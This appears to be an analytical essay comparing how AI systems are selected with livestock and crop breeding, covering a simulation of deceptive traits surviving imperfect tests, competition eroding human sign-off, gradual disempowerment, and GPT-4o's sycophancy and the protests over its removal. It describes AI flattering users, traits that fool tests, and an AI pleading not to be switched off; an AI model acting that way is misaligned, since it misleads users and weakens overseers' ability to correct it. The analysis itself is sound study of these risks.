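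Selection can also make a hidden fault more common if the fault accompanies a trait the firm selects for. Animal breeders call this a correlated response. Suppose the best-selling version wins customers with generous promises, but makes a ruinous one in every 20,000 conversations, compared with one in 100,000 for the other versions. A trial of 3,000 conversations would still miss the fault about 86 percent of the time. The firm would choose this version for its sales and get five times as many ruinous promises.

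Testing is still very useful, though it changes which faults are left. Suppose 100 versions of an agent have a serious fault, which is obvious in 80 and subtle in 20. A test that catches 95 percent of the obvious faults and none of the subtle ones removes about three quarters of the faulty versions, leaving 4 with obvious faults and 20 with subtle ones. Running the test again won't catch those 20, which survive because they resemble sound versions, just as some weeds survive because they look like wheat.

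Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated a population of AI models selected by imperfect tests. Each model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has one number for its effect on the model's test score and another for its real value to the world. Models with higher scores are more likely to be copied. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it raises the score but does harm, although nothing in the simulation lies or plans.

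In the simplest version, the share of deceptive beliefs at the start depends only on ρ, the correlation between score and value:

starting share = 1/4 − arcsin(ρ) ÷ 2π

If the test is unrelated to real value (ρ = 0), a quarter of the beliefs are deceptive. The share falls to about 10 percent at ρ = 0.8 and to zero with a perfect test.

Eicher ran the simulation 50 times at each setting. With ρ at 0, deceptive beliefs rose from 25 percent to an average of 35 percent, and the final models had almost no real value (−0.03). With a perfect test, there were no deceptive beliefs and the average value was 0.40. Yet the average test score stayed between 0.39 and 0.43 at every setting, so someone who looked only at the scores could not have told these two populations apart.

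A second version drew beliefs from a beneficial, a neutral and a deceptive cluster. The beneficial and deceptive clusters scored equally well on average. When deceptive beliefs made up 10 percent of the total at the start, they made up 32 percent at the end. When they started at 50 percent, they ended at 55 percent.

The rise from 10 to 32 percent probably exaggerates the effect of selection, because the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. The final figure counts every harmful belief that raises the score, and some of these may have come from the neutral cluster, whose average value was only slightly above zero.

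Eicher then tried several remedies. Making the evaluators steadily better at recognising real value cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but it also lowered the average score by 0.10. Used alone, updating the test questions to target common deceptive beliefs reduced real value. Combining both remedies with random mutation worked best, cutting the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raising real value by 0.12, with no detectable loss in score.

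Eicher didn't test the remedies in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three were necessary. The simulation also represents beliefs as abstract numbers and treats all evaluators alike. The results illustrate how selection can preserve a harmful trait that tests well, but they don't estimate how common such traits are in real AI.

To decide when a system is close enough to evolving to need controls, Rana and Singh would check five properties:

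- whether it can create copies of itself
- whether its instructions, memories or tools persist from one version to the next
- how new versions arise
- what selects among them
- what the system can reach, such as web browsers or cloud computers

The furniture firm's agent could have all of these except self-copying. Rana and Singh would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records. A firm that discovered a ruinous promise could then find the version in which the fault first appeared and withdraw all its descendants. The records would help less in deciding whether the firm had been selecting for the right thing.

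### What obedience removes

If AI is obedient, much of this dispute no longer matters. An obedient AI doesn't fake good behavior in a test so that it can misbehave later, and it doesn't copy itself against its owner's wishes. It also doesn't resist control as it becomes more intelligent, so nobody needs to decide whether chess programs are a good guide to future AI.

Limited testing remains a problem, because an owner can't intend or forbid what she hasn't thought of. A sales agent told to close as many sales as it can may offer a refund guarantee that nobody thought to rule out. The owner's measure of success may also be flawed. If the firm judges its agents by a month's sales, it will favour, without any deception, one that sells desks people return in the third month.

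Hendrycks's broad definition of selfishness also covers a good deal that obedient AI could do.

| Behaviour that Hendrycks counts as selfish | Could an obedient AI do it? |
|---|---|
| Pretending to share its owner's aims until it is powerful | No |
| Pleading with users not to switch it off | Yes, if its owner wants to keep subscribers |
| Making a product harder to stop using | Yes, if its owner earns more from longer use |
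| Automating a task and leaving people jobless | Yes, if its owner asks for the automation |
| Helping to build a system that eventually only AI can run | Yes, through a series of ordinary requests |
| Helping developers build AI that performs better but is harder to understand | Yes, if the developers care more about performance |

"Selfish" is a strange word for most AI systems that owners choose to copy, because the owners' wishes explain the systems' behaviour, just as breeders' tastes explain a spaniel's ears. Boudry makes this point about AI that people breed to hold users' attention. He compares it to cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be addictive, and traces the harm to human intentions such as making a profit.

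He is right about the cause, but the comparison also shows that control over production guarantees little. Tobacco companies decided how many cigarettes to make and what went into them, and smokers still died. An AI that obeys its owner won't necessarily serve users, workers and the public, who may want something different from what the owner wants.

Obedient AI can still lead to outcomes that no owner wants. Hendrycks gives the example of fishers who each do best by catching as many fish as possible, even though none of them wants the fish to disappear. Giving every fisher a perfectly obedient AI would probably wipe out the fish sooner. He concludes that "steering an AI agent is not the same as steering the system". This part of his argument doesn't depend on AI being selfish or disobedient.

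### Who sets the criterion

Boudry and Friederich show that people decide which AI to copy, while Hendrycks argues that competition sets the standard they choose by. Both can be right, as on the dairy farm where the farmer picked the cows but the buyer decided how much fat the milk should contain.

Boudry and Friederich list profit incentives, customer satisfaction, regulations and safety protocols as the standards that could keep AI domesticated. The manager of the furniture firm can write a safety protocol, but she doesn't decide what is profitable, what customers like or what the law requires. These standards may well prevent AI from becoming power-hungry, which is all Boudry and Friederich set out to show. But the standards don't ensure that she, or anyone else, gets the kind of AI they prefer.

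Hendrycks goes too far when he drops the distinction between artificial and natural selection. If every choice made under pressure is natural selection, then a farmer who breeds cows to meet a dairy's milk-fat requirement isn't practicing artificial selection. The distinction is useful because people can change some of the pressures on them. A government can tighten aircraft safety rules, for example, but it can't determine by law which beetles thrive in a rainforest. Hendrycks calls for regulation and international coordination, which could help only if people can change these pressures.

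A standard that people set can also shift without anyone deciding to change it. *The sterile society*, a 2026 paper on competition over measurable stand-ins for success, describes how competitors turn success into "an ever-moving target" as they keep improving on such a measure. If customers choose a sales agent partly by its benchmark score, a score high enough to win contracts last year may be too low this year, even though the benchmark and the customers are the same.

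The breeder's own wishes therefore count for more when more versions are good enough to keep her in business. Suppose the furniture firm tests 100 versions of its agent and can stay in business with any version that sells at least 95 percent as much as the best one. If 40 versions meet that standard, the manager can choose among them for honesty, patience or anything else she values. If margins shrink and the firm needs a version that sells within 1 percent of the best, perhaps two are left. She still approves every copy, but she has only those two to choose between.

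## How competition between owners can decide what gets copied

Farmers have long had the final say over which crops they grow, but competition narrowed the range they could afford to grow. Agricultural economists worked out how this happened.

### Cochrane's treadmill

In 1958 the economist Willard Cochrane described farming as a treadmill on which farmers have to keep adopting better methods just to earn what they earned before.

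Suppose every farm in a region spends $9,000 a year to grow 100 tonnes of wheat and sells it at $100 a tonne, for a profit of $1,000. Then a seed merchant offers a variety that yields 20 percent more and adds $500 to a farm's costs. The first farmer to sow it sells 120 tonnes at the old price and makes $2,500. Her neighbours see this and sow it too. People don't eat much more bread when it gets cheaper, so the extra wheat drives the price down, say to $87.50 a tonne.

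| Price per tonne | Profit with the new variety | Profit with the old variety |
|---|---|---|
| $100.00 | $2,500 | $1,000 |
| $87.50 | $1,000 | −$250 |

Early adopters make extra money because they sell before the price has adjusted, as Weltagrarbericht explains in its account of Cochrane's theory. After the price adjusts, the farmers who switched earn no more than they did before, and those who didn't switch lose money. Most of the lasting gain goes to people who buy bread. The process begins again when another variety arrives.

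Cochrane's theory fits the long decline in farm prices. CAPI's *Farmers as Price Takers* (2005), a Canadian study of farm returns, attributes the decline to supply growing faster than demand. Teigen's *Agricultural Policy, Technology Adoption, and Farm Structure* gives the same explanation for the United States, where farm incomes fell along with prices.

The theory fits less well with what happened to the farmers who stayed. *American Agriculture in the Twentieth Century* (Gardner, 2006) reports that the United States now produces seven times as much as in 1900 with a third of the farm labour force, and that the real price of farm products has halved. But the farms that remained in 2000 were far richer than farms had ever been, even compared with the rest of the population. So the treadmill removes the farmers who fall behind, but the ones who remain can do well.

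Farmers can fall behind even when they farm well. A farmer who can't borrow $500 for the new seed is as likely to lose her farm as one who doesn't believe in the seed. Between 1920 and 1969, the share of American farm operators who were Black fell from 14 percent to 4 percent. *King and Cochrane* (Hutchins and De Marinis, 2025) links this decline to discrimination in policies on land, education and financial assistance.

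The breeder is hard to identify here. Each farmer chooses her own seed, and nobody orders her to change it. But the price of wheat has fallen below what the old variety costs her to grow, so that variety disappears whether she switches or sells up. The other farmers together set that price, and none of them was trying to get rid of the old wheat.

### Hybrid maize

American maize growers changed varieties quickly, and economists have unusually good records of the change. Before the 1930s most growers saved seed from their own best ears, which made them small-scale breeders. Hybrid seed, which comes from crossing separate inbred lines, grows into a vigorous crop, but the grain from that crop makes poor seed, so farmers have to buy new seed every year. When farmers took up hybrids, seed companies chose the parent plants instead of the farmers.

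In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of maize land planted with hybrid seed in each state and district. He wanted to explain why the curves' starting dates, speeds and ceilings differed so much from place to place.

*Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) explains most of the differences in how quickly farmers switched to hybrid maize by profit. Hybrids yielded about 15 to 20 percent more than ordinary maize almost everywhere. A 15 percent gain is 9 extra bushels an acre on land that yields 60, but only 3 on land that yields 20. Farmers switched fastest where they gained the most bushels per acre. They were also cautious, and hardly anyone planted only hybrid seed the first time.

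The date when each region started planting hybrid maize depended on the seed companies. A hybrid bred for Iowa does badly in Alabama, so breeders had to develop new ones for each region, and they began where they expected to sell the most. Hybrids covered a tenth of the maize land in parts of Iowa by 1936, but in parts of Alabama and Georgia only after 1948. Griliches warns against blaming southern farmers for being slow, because for years nobody had offered them a good hybrid. The South's public research stations had also produced few important hybrids before the mid-1940s.

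By 1959 almost all the maize in the main growing region was hybrid. In the dry western parts of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota, the share levelled off at 30 to 60 percent. Yields there were low and unreliable, and hybrid seed paid for itself only on the better land or under irrigation, so farmers kept the old varieties where switching brought little or no gain.

This doesn't show that farmers felt forced. They tried a crop, saw that it yielded more and planted more of it, as people do when they choose freely. But they would do the same on the treadmill, so adoption figures can't settle the question any more than the number of chickens can.

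### Chickens the farmer doesn't choose

In 1950, 95 percent of American producers of broilers (chickens raised for meat) were independent, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Vertical Coordination in the Pork and Broiler Industries*. By 2011, 97 percent of broilers came from farms under contract, according to a farm survey cited in USDA's *Transparency in Poultry Grower Contracting and Tournaments* (2023).

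The contract is usually with an integrator, a company that owns the hatchery, the feed mill and the processing plant. USDA Economic Research Service's *Small farms still important in broiler production* explains that the integrator delivers chicks and feed, then collects the birds five to nine weeks later. The grower raises the birds and pays for the houses, a large investment.

Growers have no say in which birds they raise, and many used to be unable to find out the breed. Since February 2024, according to a USDA summary of the disclosure rule, the integrator has had to disclose the breeds it delivers and, when it pays growers, show how it distributed those breeds among them.

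Integrators pay most growers by tournament, ranking them against each other. A grower who gets 5 percent more meat from the same feed moves up the ranking, unless all the others improve by the same amount. Growers who dislike the terms often can't go elsewhere, since about a quarter of growers in the survey had only one integrator close enough to work for and another quarter had two. A further federal rule on growers' pay was due to take effect in July 2026, but USDA (2026) postponed it to the end of 2027.

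Integrators don't do most of the breeding either. A few companies keep pedigree flocks and multiply them over several generations to produce the birds on farms. *Evolutions in Commercial Meat Poultry Breeding* shows this structure as a pyramid. The companies sell a cross of four lines, but not the lines themselves. *Broiler genetics and the future outlook* says this protects their investment, because a customer who breeds from the cross won't get the same bird again.

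Faunalytics' *Multinational Control Of Poultry Production In Southern Africa* reports that the number of major breeding companies fell from more than 26 in 1981 to effectively two, which control about 90 percent of commercial breeding stock. Faunalytics is an animal advocacy group, but other figures also show concentration. A table in *Challenges and constraints to the sustainability of poultry farming* shows that three brands belonging to one of the two groups made up 96 percent of the chicks for broiler parent flocks in South Korea in 2021.

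The breeder of a modern broiler is therefore easier to identify than the breeder of the treadmill's wheat. A breeding company picks the parents based on what integrators will buy, and integrators choose based on what shops will buy. The grower has to accept the result. Because so few companies breed broilers, most people in the trade have no choice, but those companies could change nearly every broiler in the world if their biggest customers asked, whereas thousands of separate wheat farmers have no such company to ask. Some of the broiler companies' customers have already asked for a change by ordering slower-growing chickens.

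The furniture firm has more freedom than a chicken grower because it can change everything in its agent except the rented model. But the developer keeps the model's weights, much as the breeding company keeps its pedigree lines.

### Two owners with equal fleets

Suppose two owners, A and B, each run 100 copies of an obedient agent and spend their profits on more copies. A lets its agents act on their own, and its fleet grows 30% per cycle. B requires a person to approve every important decision, which adds wages and delays, so its fleet grows only 20% per cycle.

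| Cycles | A's copies | B's copies | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 | 130 | 120 | 52% |
| 10 | 1,379 | 619 | 69% |
| 30 | 262,000 | 23,700 | 92% |
| 60 | 686 million | 5.6 million | 99% |

The share of copies covered by human sign-off fell from half to less than 1%, even though an owner approved every copy, neither owner changed their mind about sign-off, and no agent disobeyed.

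No real fleet could grow like this for long, but the shares follow the same ratio rule as the dairy herd, whatever the size of the fleets. The ratio of A's copies to B's rises every cycle by a factor of about 1.083, which is A's growth divided by B's. How soon this matters depends on the length of a cycle. Sixty cycles take fifteen years if owners reinvest every three months, or about fourteen months if they reinvest every week.

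B may not care about its share. Its fleet is more than 50,000 times its starting size, and its customers still get decisions that a person has checked. Losing share harms B only if the two owners compete for something, such as customers or chips.

The treadmill is one way this could happen. As A and B add agents, the price of the agents' work falls, and both owners have less to reinvest. Suppose this lowers each growth factor by 0.25, to 1.05 for A and 0.95 for B. After 30 cycles, B has shrunk to about a fifth of its original copies, and its owner has to drop sign-off, find another source of money or close.

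### Separating growth from changes of mind

The share of copies under sign-off can fall because owners who use it grow more slowly, or because owners give it up. An equation that the geneticist George Price published in 1970 splits any such change into these two parts:

change in average z = Cov(w, z) ÷ w̄ + E(w × Δz) ÷ w̄

Here z is the share of an owner's copies under sign-off, so it is 0 for A and 1 for B. The owner's growth factor is w, and its average across owners is w̄. Cov(w, z) is the covariance, which is the average of w × z minus the product of their separate averages. It is negative when owners with more sign-off grow more slowly. Δz is the change in an owner's z over the cycle, and E means the average. All averages weight owners by fleet size at the start of the cycle.

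In the first cycle the average of w is 1.25 and the average of z is 0.50. The average of w × z is half of 1.20, or 0.60. The covariance is therefore 0.60 − (1.25 × 0.50) = −0.025, and dividing by 1.25 gives −0.02. The second part is zero because neither owner changed its practice. So the share under sign-off falls from 0.50 to 0.48, entirely because of the difference in growth between the owners.

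Now suppose B gets impatient and drops sign-off for a tenth of its copies during that cycle, and this doesn't yet affect its growth. Then Δz is −0.1 for B, and the second part is half of 1.20 × −0.1, divided by 1.25, which is −0.048. The share falls to 0.432, and about 70 percent of the fall now comes from B's change of practice.

The two parts need different explanations. Explaining a change within owners means finding what persuaded them, which might be advice, fear of being left behind, or tastes that widespread AI has changed. A change between owners can happen even if no owner changes their mind.

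Hybrid maize spread mainly because farmers switched to it. In an area that went from 12 to 88 percent hybrid in four years, the ratio of hybrid to ordinary maize rose about 54-fold, or about 2.7-fold each year. If no farmer had switched, and farms with hybrids had grown 15 to 20 percent faster each year in line with their yields, the change would have taken 22 to 29 years. Farmers watched their neighbours' fields and copied what worked long before faster-growing farms could have driven them out.

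Owners of AI can copy each other even faster. The two-owner example leaves out this imitation, so it probably understates how quickly sign-off could disappear. B would see A pulling ahead within a few cycles and might well copy A before the sixtieth cycle.

The equation holds for any numbers, so it doesn't explain why B grows more slowly. If B simply had a worse sales team, the first part would be the same, and we would wrongly attribute the slower growth to sign-off.

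### When a careful owner keeps its place

The result changes if buyers care enough about sign-off to pay B a premium that brings its growth up to A's. The shares then stay at half each. A smaller premium only slows the decline in B's share. If it raises B's growth to 1.26, which closes more than half of the gap, A still has 87 percent of the copies after 60 cycles.

A rule could instead require sign-off from both owners. Both would then grow by a factor of 1.20 per cycle, and B's standard would not put it at a disadvantage to A. But everyone would grow more slowly, and the rule would have to cover everyone. An owner not covered by it who starts with 1 percent of all copies and grows by a factor of 1.30 per cycle would have more than half of them after 58 cycles.

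A might also spend its profits rather than reinvest them. If A's shareholders take out a third of the profits each cycle, A grows by 1.20 as well. A's extra profit then goes to its shareholders, and B keeps its half.

| What happens | A's growth | B's growth | A's share after 60 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing intervenes | 1.30 | 1.20 | 99% |
| Buyers pay B a small premium | 1.30 | 1.26 | 87% |
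| Buyers pay B a premium that closes the gap | 1.30 | 1.30 | 50% |
| A rule requires sign-off from both | 1.20 | 1.20 | 50% |
| A's shareholders spend a third of its profits | 1.20 | 1.20 | 50% |

Finally, B may have something that A can't take. If the law reserves a fifth of the market for agents with human sign-off, as it might for medical decisions, B can keep that fifth even if it loses the rest. Similarly, a farmer who owns her land outright and eats what she grows can ignore the price of wheat. In western Kansas, the weather gave the old maize varieties this kind of protection.

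An owner's own standard for choosing which AI to copy therefore keeps its share of the population only if it doesn't slow the owner's growth relative to rivals, but it can survive as long as the owner covers its costs at the prices those rivals have brought about. A shop that uses careful agents can stay open for decades while its share of the trade shrinks. Whether that counts as people staying in charge depends on whether one cares about the individual shop or the trade as a whole.

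### *Gradual Disempowerment* and its critics

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this reasoning from firms to whole societies. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on people's work. The second reason is less obvious but perhaps more important. About 60 percent of American GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent, so firms depend on people both to make things and to buy them. If AI did the work better and more cheaply, most people would lose their wages and, with them, most of their influence over what the economy produces.

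Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight, like B in the two-owner example, to be at a serious disadvantage and possibly unable to compete. They give two reasons why the gap might widen. Employers have to follow labour laws and pay social contributions for human workers, while AI has few equivalent costs. People also stop training for a job once they expect AI to take it over. B would then find fewer people each year who could judge an agent's decisions, so human sign-off would become more expensive or less meaningful.

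A government could step in, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that it would stay independent. Companies that profit from AI can spend some of their profits lobbying against limits. A state that gets its revenue from AI firms also has less reason to please its citizens, as has happened in some states that live on oil revenue. All of this can happen without any AI disobeying, and Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each system with its designers' intentions is not enough. In the extreme case, they compare people to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence.

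This argument rests mostly on reasoning about incentives, and its weakest point is that it doesn't establish how strong those incentives are. Small and large oversight costs push firms in the same direction, but only large ones make a firm change its practices within a manager's career.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes in reply, accepts that people may lose their wages but questions whether the owners would lose anything. An owner can remove all oversight, let obedient AI make as much money as possible and keep the profits. Competition doesn't push anyone to let AI own property. The likely result is that a few people hold most of the power, which is bad for everyone else but different from humanity losing control. The notes estimate, explicitly as a guess, that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power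 or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. In a discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter adds that shareholders already profit from companies whose workings they barely understand.

The reply is right about A. If A's owner wants money, he loses nothing he values by giving up sign-off. The reply helps B much less, because B wanted a person to check the decisions. A rich owner who prefers slower, more careful agents could use some of his profits to run them, but under constant competition most of the profits end up as lower prices. The reply therefore works best for owners who face little competition.

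A related disagreement is about whether caution sets an owner back once or in every cycle. The LessWrong discussion quotes an argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano about people who spend while others save. Suppose AI with aims of its own holds 1 percent of the world's resources and devotes all of them to influencing the future, while people devote only a tenth of theirs. The AI might end up with about 10 percent of the influence instead of 1 percent. That is a real loss for people, but in his view it happens once and doesn't compound.

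In the two-owner example, if B gives up a tenth of its fleet at the start for thorough testing and then grows as fast as A, it keeps 47 percent of the copies indefinitely. If it instead gives up some growth in every cycle for sign-off, it ends up with 1 percent. An owner's share therefore depends heavily on whether she can put her judgement into an agent at the start or has to keep supplying it. Obedience favours the optimists here, since an agent that reliably does what its owner intends needs less watching. But she can't build in a view on something she hasn't thought of, and such things keep coming up in a business that changes every month.

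The notes also give reasons to doubt that the people at the top would compete until they lost control. There are only a few leading AI companies and countries, their leaders deal with each other repeatedly, and truthful AI could warn them and help them reach agreements. This is plausible for developers but much less so for the thousands of firms that run agents, which resemble wheat farmers more than they resemble the two companies at the top of the chicken trade. These firms would need a government or trade body to make the agreement for them.

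Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues more broadly that gradual scenarios like that of Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the opposition people would organise. People act on how they interpret a technology, so the mere expectation of powerful AI could set off conflict that changes the technology's course. He cites the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people then decide whether to go through.

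The two-owner example has the fault Jedlička describes. It assumes that for 60 cycles B's staff don't strike, its customers don't campaign and nobody passes a law. Any of these could change the growth factors, and history gives plenty of reason to expect some of them. But Jedlička argues that the future could go in more ways than the scenarios allow, which is weaker than showing that opposition would win. Roland's door is also less reassuring in a competitive market, because the wheat farmer was free to stay on her side of it but lost $250 a year by doing so.

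### How strong the pressure is in 2026

Most businesses in the United States do not use AI, so going without it does not generally make a business fail soon. About a quarter use it, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), and the share is rising gradually. Among computing and publishing firms it is above 60 percent. Individual workers use AI more widely than these figures suggest, but often infrequently. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53 percent of American employees said they used it at work at least a few times a year, and 16 percent said they used it every day.

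So in most trades a firm can still decline to use AI and stay in business, at least for now. Adoption varies between trades much as it did between regions on Griliches's map of maize, fast where the gain is large and slow where it is small or uncertain. Low adoption today is weak evidence of how high it will eventually go. Alabama had hardly any hybrid maize in 1940, and within twenty years the South was on its way to 70 or 80 percent.

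The evidence on profits is harder to interpret. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37 percent of companies reported that AI had affected their operating profit, a share that had stopped rising. The simplest explanation is that AI hasn't yet made much difference to most companies' results. If so, a firm gives up little by avoiding AI, or by using it slowly and checking everything.

But the treadmill would also produce a flat figure. In the wheat example, the first farmer's profit rose from $1,000 to $2,500, then fell back to $1,000 once her neighbours caught up. A survey taken then would have found no lasting effect on profit, even though nobody could afford to go back to the old seed. Prices and business closures would distinguish the two explanations, because on a treadmill customers pay less and the firms that didn't adopt lose money. Only a quarter of businesses use AI, so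 the simpler explanation seems more likely for the economy as a whole, though the treadmill may already be operating in a few trades such as software.

Software also shows most clearly what happens to sign-off. Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), and each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Engineers there increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line. If an engineer's working day is the same length as before, code that once got 45 minutes of her attention now gets about one minute. She may still approve all of it, but she can't read it as closely as she used to.

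Anthropic sells the model and has more reason than most companies to use it heavily, so its practice is a poor guide to the average firm. The surveys count the firms that use AI but don't separate those that check every decision from those that check none. A's 1.30 and B's 1.20 are invented numbers, and comparing the growth and closure rates of firms that check and firms that don't, within one trade, would give the real values.

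## How widely copied AI can change what its owners want and need

The owner who insisted on human sign-off lost ground to a rival, but she still wanted a person to check each decision. Years of running the same AI could also change what an owner wants or needs. She may come to like whatever her agents do, and so copy more agents of that kind. Or her tastes may stay the same while her staff forget how to work without the agents, and she keeps copying them because she needs them.

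The AI configurations that owners choose to copy in one round influence the standard those owners apply in the next. Livestock changed herders in a similar way, as genes for digesting fresh milk spread and let herders make more use of it. That took thousands of years, while AI might change people's tastes within weeks.

### The protests over GPT-4o

The best-documented case of people protesting to keep an AI model involves GPT-4o, which OpenAI put into ChatGPT in May 2024. OpenAI was both developer and owner, since it trained the model and ran its copies. The protesters were OpenAI's customers.

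OpenAI adjusts its models through reinforcement learning. A model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for an update in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that this and other changes had each looked beneficial, but that together they probably weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Some expert testers thought the new version felt slightly off, but the standard tests looked good and users in a small trial liked it, so OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April.

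The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the behaviour to too much weight on short-term feedback. Someone quoted by Fortune suggested that users probably prefer a flattering answer when they compare two side by side, but hate constant flattery. OpenAI selected for answers that people liked and also got flattery, which a breeder would call a correlated response.

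In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT with no transition period (Willison, 2025). *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that users protested and some cancelled their subscriptions. On 8 August OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that subscribers could keep using GPT-4o and that the company would watch usage to decide how long to offer it. Within days OpenAI made it a default again for all paying users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. In an interview reported by Windows Central, he said it was great that ChatGPT had become less of a yes-man, but "heartbreaking" to hear why users wanted the old models.

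On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and it did. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, put this at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The true number is probably higher, since ChatGPT already had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025. The percentage also understates the model's appeal, because only paying subscribers could choose it. Some subscribers tried to build their own versions through OpenAI's service for software developers, which still offered the model.

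The protesters kept GPT-4o available for six more months. OpenAI says their feedback also shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic the answers are. The trait people were attached to therefore outlasted the model, much as a bull's traits can stay in a herd through his daughters after the farmer sells him.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed*, a 2026 study of successive GPT models, cites a researcher's warning that a model trained to be emotionally attuned can lead its users to oppose its removal. Such a model would be copied for longer even if it had no aim of surviving. Users did protest the removal of GPT-4o, and *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted roughly 57,000 posts from their campaign by theme. About 15 percent described people's experiences with the model. The protests don't establish that GPT-4o changed what these people wanted, because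 nobody had measured what they wanted before they used it. Some may have been looking for a warm confidant all along.

### What flattering AI does to its users

Experiments can test for a change in what people want, because researchers decide at random who gets the flattering AI.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a critical version of GPT-4o. Those who got the flattering version rated themselves 25 percent more in the right and were 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. An earlier version of the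 paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that they also rated their likelihood of using the AI again 13 percent higher.

The comparison probably makes flattery look more powerful than it is. The researchers told the critical version to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so criticism may account for part of the gap.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, avoided this problem by comparing flattering AI with a version that took no side. In an experiment on 1,099 people, one conversation with the flattering AI did not make them blame the other person more than one with the neutral AI did.

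The main trial lasted three weeks and involved 1,364 people, some of whom used no AI. The rest had 12 conversations with an AI about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Compared with people who talked to a neutral AI, those who talked to a flattering one came 0.37 points closer, on a seven-point scale, to preferring the AI over friends and family for advice. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent as much time with other people. These effects are small, and the researchers had picked topics on which flattery was likely to do harm.

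In a separate experiment, 500 people had three exchanges each with a flattering, a neutral and a critical AI, without knowing which was which. Afterwards, 54.6 percent most wanted to continue with the flattering one. They said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Because the trials were so short, the choice mostly reflects tastes that people already had.

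The clearest evidence that AI can alter those tastes comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted the internal workings of an open model to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", or inclined to joke, claim feelings and act as if it cared about the user. 2,028 British adults each talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, while another 1,506 had a single conversation.

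After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. A developer who compared the two after one conversation would have overestimated the lasting advantage almost threefold. Yet over the month, people became sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. These versions also increased people's intention to seek AI companionship. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation between "liking" and "wanting". Four weeks of use brought no measurable benefit to mental health or social life.

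Sadness grew mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so the growth may partly be a reaction to the study ending. It is still hard to explain the rise in wanting by saying that people simply discovered a product that was good for them.

All the flattering models in these experiments did what the researchers had set them up to do, so obedience doesn't prevent the effect. The effect could reach owners as well as customers. Suppose the manager of the furniture firm asks an AI assistant whether her new discount policy is sound. If the assistant always agrees, she may grow more certain of the policy, rate the assistant more highly and buy it for all her staff. The experiments covered personal conflicts rather than business decisions, and a manager can also check her policy against sales figures. But a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab found that even non-personal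 conversations tended to increase emotional dependence, especially with heavy use.

### Skills, staff and switching costs

An owner can become dependent on AI even if her tastes don't change. In its first month with a sales agent, the furniture firm could switch to a more patient version for perhaps $2,000, the cost of rewriting some instructions. Two years later it has let its sales staff go and built its stock system around the agent, and the same switch costs $200,000. If the manager values the patient version at $30,000 a year for three years, or $90,000 in all, she would have switched in the first month but won't now. Economists call such expenses switching costs. The firm may have saved every file of the old agent, but those files can't bring back the staff and stock system it had before.

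A firm can lose a skill even if no employee forgets it. Suppose 20 employees know how to do a job without AI, 15 percent of them leave each year, and their replacements have only ever worked with AI agents. About nine of the 20 remain after five years, and about four after ten. Maize growers lost the skill of picking the best ears for sowing in a similar way, because those who bought hybrid seed every year had no reason to teach it to their children.

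Claude now writes most of the code at Anthropic. Going by the figures in the company's October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic would produce about 2 percent as much code if Claude became unavailable and every engineer went back to the 2024 pace. The loss of useful work would be smaller, because the amount of code is a poor measure of it. But the loss would still be large, even if the engineers were as skilled as ever, because the company has planned its work around the higher output.

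The filing doesn't show whether the engineers are still as skilled. Engineers who direct and review code may keep their judgement but become less fluent at writing it, and finding out would require testing them without the model.

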